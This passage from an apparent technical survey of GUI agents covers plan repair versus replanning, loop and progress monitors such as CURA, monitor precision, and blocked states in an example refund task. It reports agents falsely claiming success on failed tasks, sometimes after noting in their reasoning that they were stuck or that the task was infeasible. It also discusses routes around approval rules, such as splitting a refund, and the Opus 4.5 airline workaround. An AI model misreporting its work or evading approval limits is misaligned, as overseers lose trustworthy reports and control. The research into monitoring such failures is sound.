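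- **Hierarchical repair:** IPyHOPPER repairs the old itinerary without a language model.
- **Local editing:** a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several disruptions | Items kept, one disruption | Tokens per case, one disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plan, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 1,369 |
| New plan, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 65% | 938 |
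| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 0 |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 23,469 |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 92% | 19,486 |

Some of the single-disruption tests also have no solution, and a system passes these by recognising that. In the 375 solvable cases, hierarchical repair found a valid itinerary 96% of the time by changing one item. The new plans changed between six and seven items on average, so they discarded bookings that could have stayed.

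This strongly supports the third premise, but only for plans that were sound to begin with, because Yuan and colleagues started from valid itineraries and then broke them. A GUI agent writes its own plan, which may be unsound from the start. About a third of the genuine failures in the audit by Dong and colleagues began with planning.

### Is a repair cheaper?

In classical planning, a program knows what each available action requires and changes, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that in the worst case, changing an old plan is no easier than making a new one. This holds for hard planning problems even if the old and new goals differ in only one condition.

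Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than making a new one, because it rules out solutions that would otherwise be acceptable. For some kinds of problem, a planner can find a new plan quickly, but finding one that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case.

These theorems refute the claim that repair is guaranteed to save computation. They don't show that it usually fails to, and Nebel and Koehler expect savings in some situations. They also distinguish between reusing a plan to save effort and preserving a plan because changing it would itself cause problems. In the second case, a harder search may be worthwhile. Also, a GUI agent that clicks a missed button again is not searching for the largest part of its plan that it can keep.

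Experiments with classical planners were more favourable to repair. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared a program that adapted the existing plan with planning from scratch. The repaired plans stayed closer to the originals, which the paper calls stability, and the program could produce them more efficiently. In one set of tests, according to figures quoted by Tewari, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the original plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* also describes repair as often much better than planning from scratch.

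The result on stability applies to GUI agents better than the result on speed. Fox and colleagues measured the time a program needed to search for a plan, but a language model can write a plan for a refund in a single call and may need another call to repair it. In the travel tests, local editing used 17 to 24 times as many tokens as a new plan after one disruption, and 32 to 42 times as many after several. Those ratios depend on the particular systems, since a solver did most of the planning for the new plans, but they show that finding a small change to a plan can still take many tokens.

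Most of a GUI agent's work is in carrying out the plan. Unlike a restart, a new plan needn't discard finished work, but it wastes work when it sends the agent back through pages it has already dealt with, and it is dangerous when it repeats an action the agent has already taken, such as submitting the refund. Returning to an earlier state is also risky. Bang and colleagues warn that an agent that does this inaccurately may drift further off course.

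Failed repairs also take many steps. Sonnet 5 took an average of 29 steps on each feasible subgoal it never completed, about three times as many as on each one it completed.

Tewari combines these costs in a mathematical model. Let $d$ be the share of the plan that a failure affects. Repair is better than a new plan when

$$c_R(d) + \Delta(d) + \sigma n\,\delta_R(d) < c_P + \sigma n\,\delta_P.$$

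Here $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the costs of producing a repair and a new plan, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. The old plan has $n$ actions. A repair changes a share $\delta_R$ of them, and a new plan changes a share $\delta_P$. The "stability price" $\sigma$ is the cost of each change to people or other agents who rely on the old plan. For example, if a manager has approved the refund procedure, a different procedure may need new approval.

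With the values that Tewari uses for illustration, the formula gives the largest share of the plan that a failure can affect before a new plan becomes the better choice:

| | New plan costs 3 | New plan costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes cost nobody anything ($\sigma = 0$) | 32% | 6% |
| Each change costs 0.25 | 65% | 50% |

When making a new plan takes almost no effort and nobody relies on the old one, the agent should replan after nearly every disturbance. Tewari concludes that as planning takes less effort, other people's reliance on a plan becomes the only reason to keep it.

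That conclusion is too strong for current agents. The basic model assumes that a new plan is as good as the best one available, but a language model may leave out a requirement or lose track of what it has already done. Tewari does include the risk of a failed plan in an extension of the basic model. The table also holds the cost of repair constant, although a cheaper language model would lower the costs of both repair and replanning. The theory has been checked only by computation, not by experiments on agents.

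### The case for a new plan

Local repair can't fix a wrong plan. If the agent intends to use a "Bulk refund" menu that doesn't exist, or has misunderstood which invoice the user meant, correcting individual clicks only takes it further in the wrong direction. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan. Agents also tend to keep a plan after the facts have changed, as they did with the purchase orders in *OSWorld 2.0*.

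A plan can also be inadequate because the agent wrote it before seeing the relevant pages. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) describes a web agent whose planner rewrites the plan after every step, and reports gains from doing so. In one task, the agent has to follow the top contributor to a software project. The original plan can only include a step to identify that person. Once the agent opens the list of contributors, the planner adds the name to the remaining plan, so the agent doesn't have to remember it separately.

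This is good evidence for updating plans often, but weaker evidence for discarding them. The updated plan in the example keeps the goal and fills in a detail that the original had to leave open. In the terms used for the refund, that is closer to a local repair than to full re-planning.

The travel experiments provide a cleaner test of starting over. When several bookings failed at once, new plans made with Gemini succeeded in 93% of cases and hierarchical repair in 89%, a difference of eight cases out of 200. New plans made with the two weaker models succeeded in 84% and 86%, both below repair. Yuan and colleagues changed the method and the search limits along with the approach, so these differences don't isolate the effect of replanning. Still, they suggest that making a new plan is a good way to recover from widespread failures only if the planner is strong.

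An agent doesn't have to commit to one approach in advance. *Plover*'s planner can edit one step, replace a short sequence or restructure the whole plan. In each case it keeps the completed steps as a fixed record and changes only the remaining steps. For the refund, the record shows that the agent has already clicked Submit, so even a new plan can begin by checking the ledger.

### Agents that keep no plan

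Many GUI agents have no written plan and choose each action afresh from the screen and the history. For these agents, local repair and replanning differ very little. When an agent misses a button and clicks it again, it is making a local repair, but it is also in effect replanning, as it does at every step.

Local repair and a new plan differ again when the history contains a mistake. An agent that has recorded "opened the correct invoice" will probably build on that statement, even if the invoice is the wrong one. It can choose any action, but its earlier conclusions still act as a plan. For this kind of agent, the practical choice is how much of the history to trust. A local repair keeps the history and corrects the latest error. Making the equivalent of a new plan means returning to the user's instruction, checking the current state again and dropping conclusions that the agent can't confirm.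 The agent should still rely on the harness's log of committed actions.

Without a written plan, a person has nothing to approve in advance, and the agent has no list of subgoals to help it find where a run went wrong. But the agent also can't blindly follow a plan that no longer makes sense. An agent can get some of both benefits by keeping a short list of subgoals and choosing the individual clicks as it goes.

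### When to repair and when to replan

The evidence favours local repair for failures that the agent notices quickly and can explain, and a new plan for failures that undermine later work:

| | Favours local repair | Favours a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A missed click, a slow page or an expired session | A misread instruction, a missing feature or a changed rule |
| Time of discovery | Right after the step | After other work has come to rest on the error |
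| Later steps | Another action can supply what they need | They need something the agent can no longer obtain |
| Earlier repairs | The first attempt on this subgoal | Several repairs have failed or made the plan more awkward |
| Other people | Someone has approved the plan or relies on it | Nobody else depends on it |
| Planner | Weak or expensive | Strong and cheap |

When the agent doesn't know which column applies, it can investigate before choosing. Tewari shows that this is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose half of the failures of some kind are shallow, and repairing one saves ten steps compared with making a new plan. The other half are deep, and trying to repair one wastes twenty steps. Without more information, the agent should make a new plan. If it investigates first, it can save ten steps in half of the cases, so the investigation is worth up to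 five steps. It takes one or two steps to open the invoice and check whether a colleague has cancelled it.

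## Detecting that an agent is making no progress

An agent can keep repairing steps and rewriting its plan without getting any closer to its goal. Suppose the accounts system expects a decimal comma, so the amount should be entered as "120,00". The agent types "120.00" and clicks Submit, and the form shows the message "Invalid amount". The agent clears the field, types "120.00" again and gets the same message. Every click lands where it should, and retyping the amount is a sensible response to the first error, but the agent may keep doing it until its budget runs out.

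This agent is stuck, meaning it is making no progress even though a permitted way forward exists. If the system refused every refund on this invoice, the agent would be blocked, and typing the amount differently would not help.

A step makes progress if it brings the current subgoal closer or gives the agent information that changes what it does next. Opening three wrong menus in search of "New refund" is progress if the agent then rules those menus out. Reading the same error message a third time isn't. A monitor usually can't observe progress directly and has to rely on signs such as repetition, but ordinary work can produce the same signs:

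| Behaviour | What the monitor records | Why the agent isn't stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a long report | Repeated waits, same screen | The server is still working |
| Scrolling through the ledger | The same action many times | Each screen shows new rows |
| Entering forty refunds from a list | The same clicks on the same form | The ledger gains an entry each time |
| Slow work on an awkward page | Many steps for one subgoal | More of the form is correct than before |

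Agents sometimes repeat themselves more in successful runs than in failed ones. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, counted how often agents returned to a kind of action they had already used. A coding agent did so 55 times on average in failed runs and 25 times in successful ones. Web agents showed the opposite pattern, with 6 returns in failed runs and 10 in successful ones, as did a collection of desktop runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that the successful web agents were exploring productively.

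### Repeated actions and recurring screens

The simplest loop detector stores a short code, or hash, for each action and raises an alarm when the same code appears twice within the last few steps. This rule would stop an agent that scrolls twice in a row. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it along with more tolerant rules, which require several repetitions or check whether the state has changed. Some agents lack even the simplest rule. Shao and colleagues found that Windows-Use keeps typing into a field that has stopped responding.

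*Plover* reduces false alarms by requiring two signs at once:

1. The harness reduces each action to its type, such as click, scroll or wait, and looks for sequences that repeat more than a set number of times.
2. It computes a perceptual hash of every screenshot, a string of 64 bits that records the rough pattern of light and dark. Similar pictures get similar strings. If consecutive strings differ in only a few bits for several steps, the harness treats the screen as unchanged.

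When both signs are present, Plover halts the step, marks it as failed and proposes a recovery step for the user to inspect. Scrolling through new rows doesn't normally trigger a halt, because the screen changes. In the repair experiment with 26 failed tasks, recovery steps of this kind helped in nine cases, three of which used no other kind of repair.

Typing "120.00" into a small field barely changes the pattern of light and dark that the rough hash captures, so Plover would probably catch the agent with the decimal comma. But it might also flag an agent that is correctly filling in one small cell after another, because that changes the picture just as little.

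The Loop Breaker that Han and colleagues built into VLAA-GUI runs after every action. It uses two counts, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the screen before it:

$$n^a_t = \left|\{i \in \{t-1, t\} : a_i = a_t,\ o_{i+1} \approx o_i\}\right|, \qquad n^o_t = \left|\{i \in \{t-2, t-1, t\} : o_i \approx o_t\}\right|.$$

There are three tiers of response:

- **Change of method.** If $n^a_t$ reaches 2, the agent has taken the same action twice in a row with no visible change. It must switch to another way of interacting, for instance from the mouse to a keyboard shortcut.
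- **Change of strategy.** If $n^o_t$ reaches 3, the last three screens were the same. The agent must change its overall approach, for instance by editing a file with a program instead of going through menus.
- **Outside judgement.** Another model call reads the recent history and returns "keep" or "switch". After a "switch", the agent may not repeat the action it was stuck on.

The two counts cover only a few recent steps. If the agent in the decimal comma example repeatedly clears the field, types the amount and submits, consecutive screens differ and neither count reaches its limit. Only the model call can catch this loop, and in the experiments that call used the same model as the agent. The counts can also raise false alarms, since two waits in a row on a slow page meet the first condition.

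With a limit of 100 steps, the Loop Breaker reduced the share of failed OSWorld tasks that contained loops from 20.7% to 16.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 12.1% to about 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of all steps that the agent wasted in loops fell from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet. The effect on task success varied much more:

| Model and benchmark | Step limit | Success without Loop Breaker | Success with Loop Breaker |
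|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 58.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 55.8% | 61.0% |

The gains were larger with the tighter step limit, probably because an agent with few steps is less likely to finish if it wastes any. The Loop Breaker made no real difference for Sonnet, the stronger model, when it had 100 steps. Sonnet seldom looped and had enough steps to get out of most loops.

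*CANDID* uses a model to check a suspected loop before the agent takes its next action. The model receives the recent steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and judges whether that action would continue the loop. Recovery starts only if the model confirms the loop or indicates that the agent needs a new strategy. The model also lists actions to avoid and suggests an alternative direction.

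Kumar and colleagues tested how well repetition counts alone detect a lack of progress. They judged 15 long runs by hand and compared their verdicts with those of a rule that looked for a sequence of three actions recurring at least three times over more than 40 steps, with few new actions in between. The rule matched their verdicts on 12 runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was formatting table cells one at a time, and it missed agents that rotated through different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence. They conclude that a reliable loop breaker needs direct evidence of progress, such as a completed milestone or a change in the saved file. In a task with forty refunds, the harness could count the entries in the ledger.

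### CURA: an alarm from several weak signals

Agents are poor at reporting that they are stuck, so the simpler method of asking them is unreliable. Kumar and colleagues studied an agent that completed 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks and claimed success on 64 of the 71 it failed. In about 9,100 calls, it never used its tool for declaring failure.

The agent was often more candid in its reasoning than in its final report. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later declared the task done. Claims of success were also less reliable in longer runs. Those made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, but those made after more than fifty steps were right only 41% of the time.

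CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built, therefore ignores what the agent reports about its success. It uses only records that the harness already keeps, and makes no calls to a language model. At each step it computes six signals:

- **Changes of mind:** how often the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps contains phrases such as "not working", "try again" or "different approach". The list has sixteen patterns.
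- **Unusual steps:** how far the step's duration, output length, reasoning length and effect on the screen depart from those of successful steps of the same type.
- **Surprise:** how much the next screen differs from the prediction of a simple model trained on successful runs.
- **Output:** how many tokens the agent produces.
- **Spread of visits:** how evenly the agent's visits are distributed over the screens it has seen.
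- **Novelty:** how different the current screen is from earlier ones. A run that stops reaching new screens counts as riskier.

CURA converts each signal to standard deviations from its normal value, gives it a sign so that higher means riskier, and adds up the six results to get a score $S_t$. A single high score means little, so CURA keeps a running sum, using a method from quality control called CUSUM:

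$$W_0 = 0, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5).$$

The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 makes the sum drift back towards zero while the run looks normal. The sum can't go below zero, so a smooth start doesn't offset later trouble.

With a threshold of 16.97, the refund might go as follows (the scores are invented):

| Step | What happens | $S_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
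| 1 | The agent opens the invoice | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | The refund page loads slowly | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | The form appears | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | The agent submits 120.00 and gets an error | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | It retypes the amount | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | It submits and gets the same error | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 7 | It retypes the amount | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| 8 | It submits and gets the same error | 5.0 | 17.0 |

The slow page at step 2 raises the sum a little, but the next step brings it back to zero. The repeated errors push it over the threshold at step 8, even though no single score in the table is extreme. A score of 5.0 means the six signals average less than one standard deviation above normal.

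#### Setting the threshold

CURA needs no examples of failure to set its threshold. Kumar and colleagues divide the successful runs into two parts and use one to learn what normal values look like. On the other, they try thresholds from the strictest downwards, using a statistical test to check that no more than a chosen share of successful runs would set off an alarm. They keep the last threshold before one fails the test. This gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the chosen limit.

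That guarantee covers only false alarms, so CURA can miss any number of failures without violating it. It also holds only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger planner and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms calibrated in the same way. One keeps a running sum of output tokens alone, and the other goes off after a fixed number of steps.

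| False-alarm limit | CURA's actual false alarms | Failures CURA caught | Median steps before the end | Caught by tokens alone | Caught by a step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 26.8% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 38.0% | 46.5% |

At the middle setting, CURA caught 30 of the 71 failures. An alarm that always went off at step 40 caught 24, with almost the same false-alarm rate. On successful runs not used for calibration, CURA stayed within its limits on average, but its detection rate was three to five percentage points lower.

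The advantage almost disappears if the monitor can wait until the run is over. Given one failed and one successful run, the total token count ranks the failed one as riskier 80% of the time, and CURA's full risk score does so 83% of the time. Chance could explain this difference. Failed runs are longer, and much of what CURA measures is related to length. For a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, adding the other signals to length made the ranking slightly worse.

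CURA catches failures in which the agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of the failures in tasks involving several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none of the five in document-editing and media-player tasks. The failures it missed were mostly short runs in which the agent worked smoothly and then wrongly claimed success. An agent that refunds the wrong invoice in twelve steps would look normal throughout, so this kind of monitor can't replace checking the result.

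### What the alarms were good for

An alarm shows that a run is probably going wrong, but the signals reveal little about why. Kumar and colleagues tried to use these signals to predict which failures a better plan would fix, but did barely better than chance. They therefore tested what happened when a stronger model stepped in.

They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks in two ways. In one, Claude Opus 5 replaced the planner from the start of every run. In the other, the original agent worked alone until CURA raised an alarm, using the threshold for 20% false alarms. Claude Opus 5 then looked at the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screenshot, and either gave the agent a short correction or made it replan. It could intervene at most twice per task.

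Each method recovered 23 tasks, 17 of which were recovered by both. The alarm brought in the stronger model on only 38 of the 70 runs.

These recoveries are weaker evidence for the alarm than they appear. Agents behave differently from run to run, so rerunning the task could by itself account for about 13 of the 23 recoveries in each group. The experiment also didn't include interventions at random moments, so it can't show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

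The same threshold flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs. When rerun with interventions, 38 of those tasks still succeeded. Gaining 23 tasks and losing 8 raised the number completed from 290 to 305, or from 80.3% to 84.5%. Two of the eight losses involved no intervention, so they were probably due to chance.

The supervisor rescued 33% of failures and spoiled 2.8% of successes. At those rates, by the condition that Vasudev and colleagues derived for interventions, it would help any agent that fails more than about 8% of its tasks. If chance accounts for 13 of the recoveries and two of the losses, this break-even point rises to about 13%. The best systems on OSWorld-Verified now fail about 10% of their tasks, so it is unclear whether they would benefit, though their own rescue and damage rates would differ.

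Stopping the run at each alarm worked much less well. With a threshold set for 10% false alarms, it saved 27% of the steps and 28% of the output tokens, but full success fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. The false alarms explain this loss, since a tenth of the 290 successful runs is 29 tasks, or 8% of the total. A stricter threshold with 2% false alarms still saved 18% of the tokens and lowered full success by only 1.6 points, which may be acceptable where a person can take over the unfinished tasks.

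### How precision depends on the failure rate

An agent's failure rate often makes a monitor look better or worse than it is, as in Cho and colleagues' work on agent traces. They use recorded runs to build an automaton in which each state is a kind of action and an arrow connects two states if one has followed the other. Their monitor follows a live run through the automaton and raises an alarm when the agent keeps returning to the same few states. They tested it on coding and customer-service agents, which don't operate graphical interfaces.

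| Runs | Share that failed | Alarms that were right (precision) | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, coding | 84% | 86% | 96% |
| Airline customer service | 60% | 76% | 79% |
| Retail customer service | 33% | 31% | 60% |
| SWE-smith, coding | 16% | 16% | 100% |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm on every run would have been right 84% of the time. Judging from the figures, the monitor flagged about 84% of SWE-agent's successful runs as well as nearly all the failed ones. On SWE-smith it flagged practically every run, so its precision was essentially the failure rate. The alarm added much information only on the airline tasks.

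If a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of successes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $d$ = 42.3% and $f$ = 6.6%, as for CURA, about 61% of alarms are correct when 20% of runs fail. The same monitor's alarms would be correct 97% of the time for an agent that fails as often as SWE-agent, but only 25% of the time for one that fails in 5% of runs. Precision therefore tends to fall as agents improve, even if the monitor gets no worse.

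A detector can also score well by recognising hard tasks instead of runs that are going wrong. CURA ranked failed runs above successful ones 69% of the time from the preliminary checks on the task, before the agent had acted. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task.

The distinction affects how to respond. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, argues that the cause of a failure determines whether retrying, switching models or stopping can help. Another attempt may be enough after an unlucky run, but it will probably fail if the task is beyond the model.

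### An alarm is worth what the response achieves

The alarm is the same whether the agent needs a restart or a hint. If the agent keeps submitting "120.00", for example, a restart would probably lead it back to the same error, while a hint about the decimal comma would solve the problem in one step.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference with simulated robot arms. They saved the complete state of each run at regular intervals, then restored each saved state many times to try different responses from it. They counted a failed run as recoverable if, at some saved point, a response had at least an even chance of success.

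For one robot model, 14 of 66 failures were recoverable if the robot simply continued. That rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a scripted manoeuvre of pausing, releasing any object it held and backing away. In another setting, the same manoeuvre reduced recovery: 41 of 87 failures were recoverable with it, compared with 51 if the robot just continued. Whether a run can still be recovered therefore depends on the available responses as well as the state of the run.

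The paper also calculates when it is worth stopping a run and starting again. In the main test, 13.7% of runs failed, all by reaching the 220-step limit. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133. A correct alarm saved 87 steps, equivalent to about a tenth of a reset, while a false alarm required a whole reset and another attempt at the task. On these figures, restarting flagged runs would be worthwhile only if the monitor flagged no more than 1% of successful runs, and it flagged 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two main settings.

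The exact limits don't carry over to GUI agents because they assume that a reset costs ten times as much as a typical successful attempt. That is plausible for a robot but not for a test machine that resets in seconds. But the monitor also cost more than it saved when the researchers assumed a reset cost only twice as much as an attempt.

Using the scripted manoeuvre instead of a reset reduced the monitors' net harm by a factor of 3 to 13. In the two main settings, however, no monitor clearly did better than never intervening. Their detection scores did little to predict this. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so a program that only counted steps could perfectly separate failed from successful runs after they ended.

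Better prediction alone may have limited value for language-model agents too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), by the same team as *The Intervention Paradox*, estimates that even perfect prediction would raise the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting a run has its own drawbacks.

An alternative is to train the monitor to predict whether intervening will help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs in a simulated household up to a given point, then tried different actions from there. They trained two monitors with the same inputs and design, one to predict failure and the other to predict the benefit of intervening. The average loss relative to the best available choice was 0.51 with the first monitor and 0.09 with the second. The gains were small on two sets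 of reasoning problems. The method also needs a test machine, because experimenters have to return to the same state repeatedly.

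## Blocked states: when no safe way forward exists

Hints, retries and new plans help only if some way forward remains. When the accounts system requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100.00, for example, the agent should stop and tell someone. Agents often carry on instead, partly because it is hard to confirm that no way forward exists.

### What makes a state blocked

A state is blocked if no permitted sequence of actions reaches the goal safely within the budget. This depends on four things besides the state itself:

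- the goal $G$, here a refund of 120.00 on invoice 4417
- the permitted actions $A$, meaning those that the agent can perform and has the authority to perform
- the safety constraints $C$, which rule out certain situations along the way, such as a second payment
- the budget $B$ of steps, time or money

In symbols, the state $s$ is blocked if no sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of actions from $A$, leading through the situations $s_1, \dots, s_n$, satisfies

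$$s_n \in G, \qquad s_1, \dots, s_n \in C, \qquad \sum_i \text{cost}(a_i) \le B.$$

A change to any of the four can unblock the state. For example, a manager's approval enlarges $A$, and a customer's acceptance of a credit note changes $G$. The set $A$ includes only what the agent can do by itself. If it included asking the manager, a state would be blocked only when nobody could help, and the definition would not help the agent decide when to ask.

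Several other situations look similar but call for different responses:

| Situation | In the refund task | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | It keeps typing "120.00" where the form expects "120,00" | Try another method |
| Waiting | The ledger page is still loading | Wait, up to a deadline |
| Infeasible task | The accounts system has no refund function | Report this before changing anything |
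| Ambiguous instruction | The task is to refund J. Martin, and there are two | Ask which one |
| Unauthorised route | A manager has left a session open on the same computer | Leave the session alone and report the block |

An infeasible task is blocked from the start. An ambiguous instruction leaves several ways forward, each to a different goal, but many studies still count such tasks as blocked. If the only way forward is unauthorised, the state is blocked even though the software would accept the click.

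### Five obstacles

The definition should count only sequences of actions that the agent could choose using information it has or can properly obtain. Otherwise, an agent that reaches a login prompt without the password would not count as blocked, because some sequence of keystrokes is the right password. With this restriction, the agent is blocked at the prompt unless the user has given it an account, in which case logging in is just a step it still has to take.

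A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Even if an agent can solve one, it isn't permitted to do so when the site forbids automated access. Having a person solve the puzzle removes the obstacle only if the site allows an agent to continue afterwards.

Whether a missing feature blocks the agent depends on what other software it may use. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which generates practice tasks for GUI agents, includes deliberately infeasible ones, such as converting a picture into true vector graphics in GIMP, an editor that works with pixels. The agent can reject some of these tasks immediately, but for others it has to open the right menu and confirm that the option is absent. One of the agents that Bang and colleagues tested had permission to install other applications. An agent with that permission could use a different program for the picture, unless the user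 insisted on GIMP. An agent on an office computer probably lacks that permission.

Whether a server outage blocks an agent depends on how much time the agent has. An agent with an hour left can wait out a five-minute outage, but it is blocked if the outage lasts until the next day. The agent usually doesn't know how long the outage will last, so it needs a deadline after which it reports the outage.

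The agent could avoid the need for a manager's approval of the 120.00 refund by entering two refunds of 60.00, each below the limit. Every click would be permitted, but splitting the refund would defeat the approval rule, which exists so that a manager looks at refunds of this size. $A$ therefore has to reflect the purpose of the rules as well as the list of buttons the agent may click.

Some indirect routes are legitimate. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's announcement of that model. In the test, agents were supposed to refuse to change a basic economy booking because the airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets. Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin, then changed the flight, which Anthropic called a legitimate solution. An airline that sells upgrades presumably accepts the flight changes they allow, whereas a manager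 would probably object to the split refund. An agent that is unsure whether a route is legitimate should ask.

### Why failed attempts don't prove a block

Failed attempts can't prove that there is no way forward, because the agent may have overlooked the right menu. The airline test was built on the mistaken belief that no way forward existed.

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the agent is blocked. Suppose a safe way forward exists in 80% of similar cases, and each attempt has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. The chance that one exists falls to 40% after five failures and 10% after ten. This holds only if the attempts differ, because repeating the same click on a page that has stopped changing provides almost no new evidence.

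Direct evidence that a task is blocked can be much stronger than a series of failures. A message that refunds above 100.00 need approval identifies the rule, and a help page may confirm that the program lacks a feature. The agent should look for such evidence before trying many variations, although messages can be wrong or out of date.

A block is hard to prove even under controlled conditions. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built tasks meant to be infeasible for agents that call software functions. They ran three models on ordinary tasks, found the functions that all the successful runs used and removed them. Two annotators examined 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. The rest could still be completed with the remaining functions. The annotators had a complete list of the available functions, which a GUI agent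 rarely has.

### When to stop trying

Since certainty is rarely available, the agent has to decide whether another attempt is worth the risk. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of success, success is worth 10, trying costs 1, and the attempt might do harm that costs 100. If $h$ is the chance of harm, the attempt is worth making only if

$$0.3 \times 10 - 1 - 100h > 0,$$

so the agent should stop once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. More generally, with a chance of success $p$, a value $v$, a cost $c$ and a possible loss $L$, the limit is

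$$h^* = \frac{pv - c}{L}.$$

Each failure lowers $p$ and therefore tightens the limit. The table combines the rule with the example of repeated attempts, using the same values for success, cost and harm:

| Failures so far | Chance that a way exists | Chance that the next attempt works | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 66% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% | 0.2% |
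| 6 | 32% | 9.6% | None |

After six failures, another attempt isn't worth its cost even if it is harmless.

The rule so far assumes that stopping is worth nothing, but stopping has value if a person can finish the refund. Suppose handing over is worth 4 after subtracting the person's time, and the agent can still hand over after a harmless failure. In the original example, with a 30% chance of success, the highest acceptable chance of harm then falls from 2% to about 0.8%.

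An agent can't reliably tell a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance, but it can usually tell whether an action only looks something up or changes something. Opening a help page carries almost no risk, so the agent can keep looking as long as that is worth the time. If an action is irreversible, even a small doubt is enough reason to stop.

### How well agents recognise blocks on a screen

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on screenshots, mostly from phones. Each test asks for a single next action. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as an order to click the delete button to save a file. Others don't match the screen, such as an order to click the red button when every button is blue. In both cases the correct action is to end the task and report the conflict.

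The models handled over 70% of the feasible instructions correctly but stopped on fewer than 10% of the infeasible ones. The researchers then added a prompt that told the models to check each instruction for contradictions and compare it with the screen. The table shows the results before and after this change:

| Model | Feasible instructions handled correctly | Stopped when the instruction contradicted itself | Stopped when it didn't fit the screen |
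|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% → 76% | 4% → 51% | 1% → 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% → 67% | 31% → 59% | 12% → 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77% → 77% | 9% → 47% | 7% → 37% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 75% → 74% | 1% → 2% | 2% → 4% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84% → 84% | 0.2% → 0.9% | 0.2% → 0.8% |

GPT-5 evidently had much of the necessary ability but didn't use it until prompted. The last two models, which are specially trained to operate interfaces, barely responded. Huang and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model favour executable actions. However, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another specialised model, rose from 5% to 24% on both kinds of conflict.

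Some agents never checked the instruction, while others mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and clicked anyway. In one failed OSWorld run, the agent that Kumar and colleagues studied wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported the task as done.

Blocks that appear later in a task are harder to recognise. In a small test with 50 longer tasks, the conflict became visible only after several steps, for example when the agent reached a page that lacked the item it needed. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of these tasks, and in 12% with the extra prompt.

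#### Blind goal-directedness

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term "blind goal-directedness" for agents' tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on OSWorld desktops. A third have harmful content in a file or message that the agent has to handle, a third leave out important details, and a third are contradictory or impossible.

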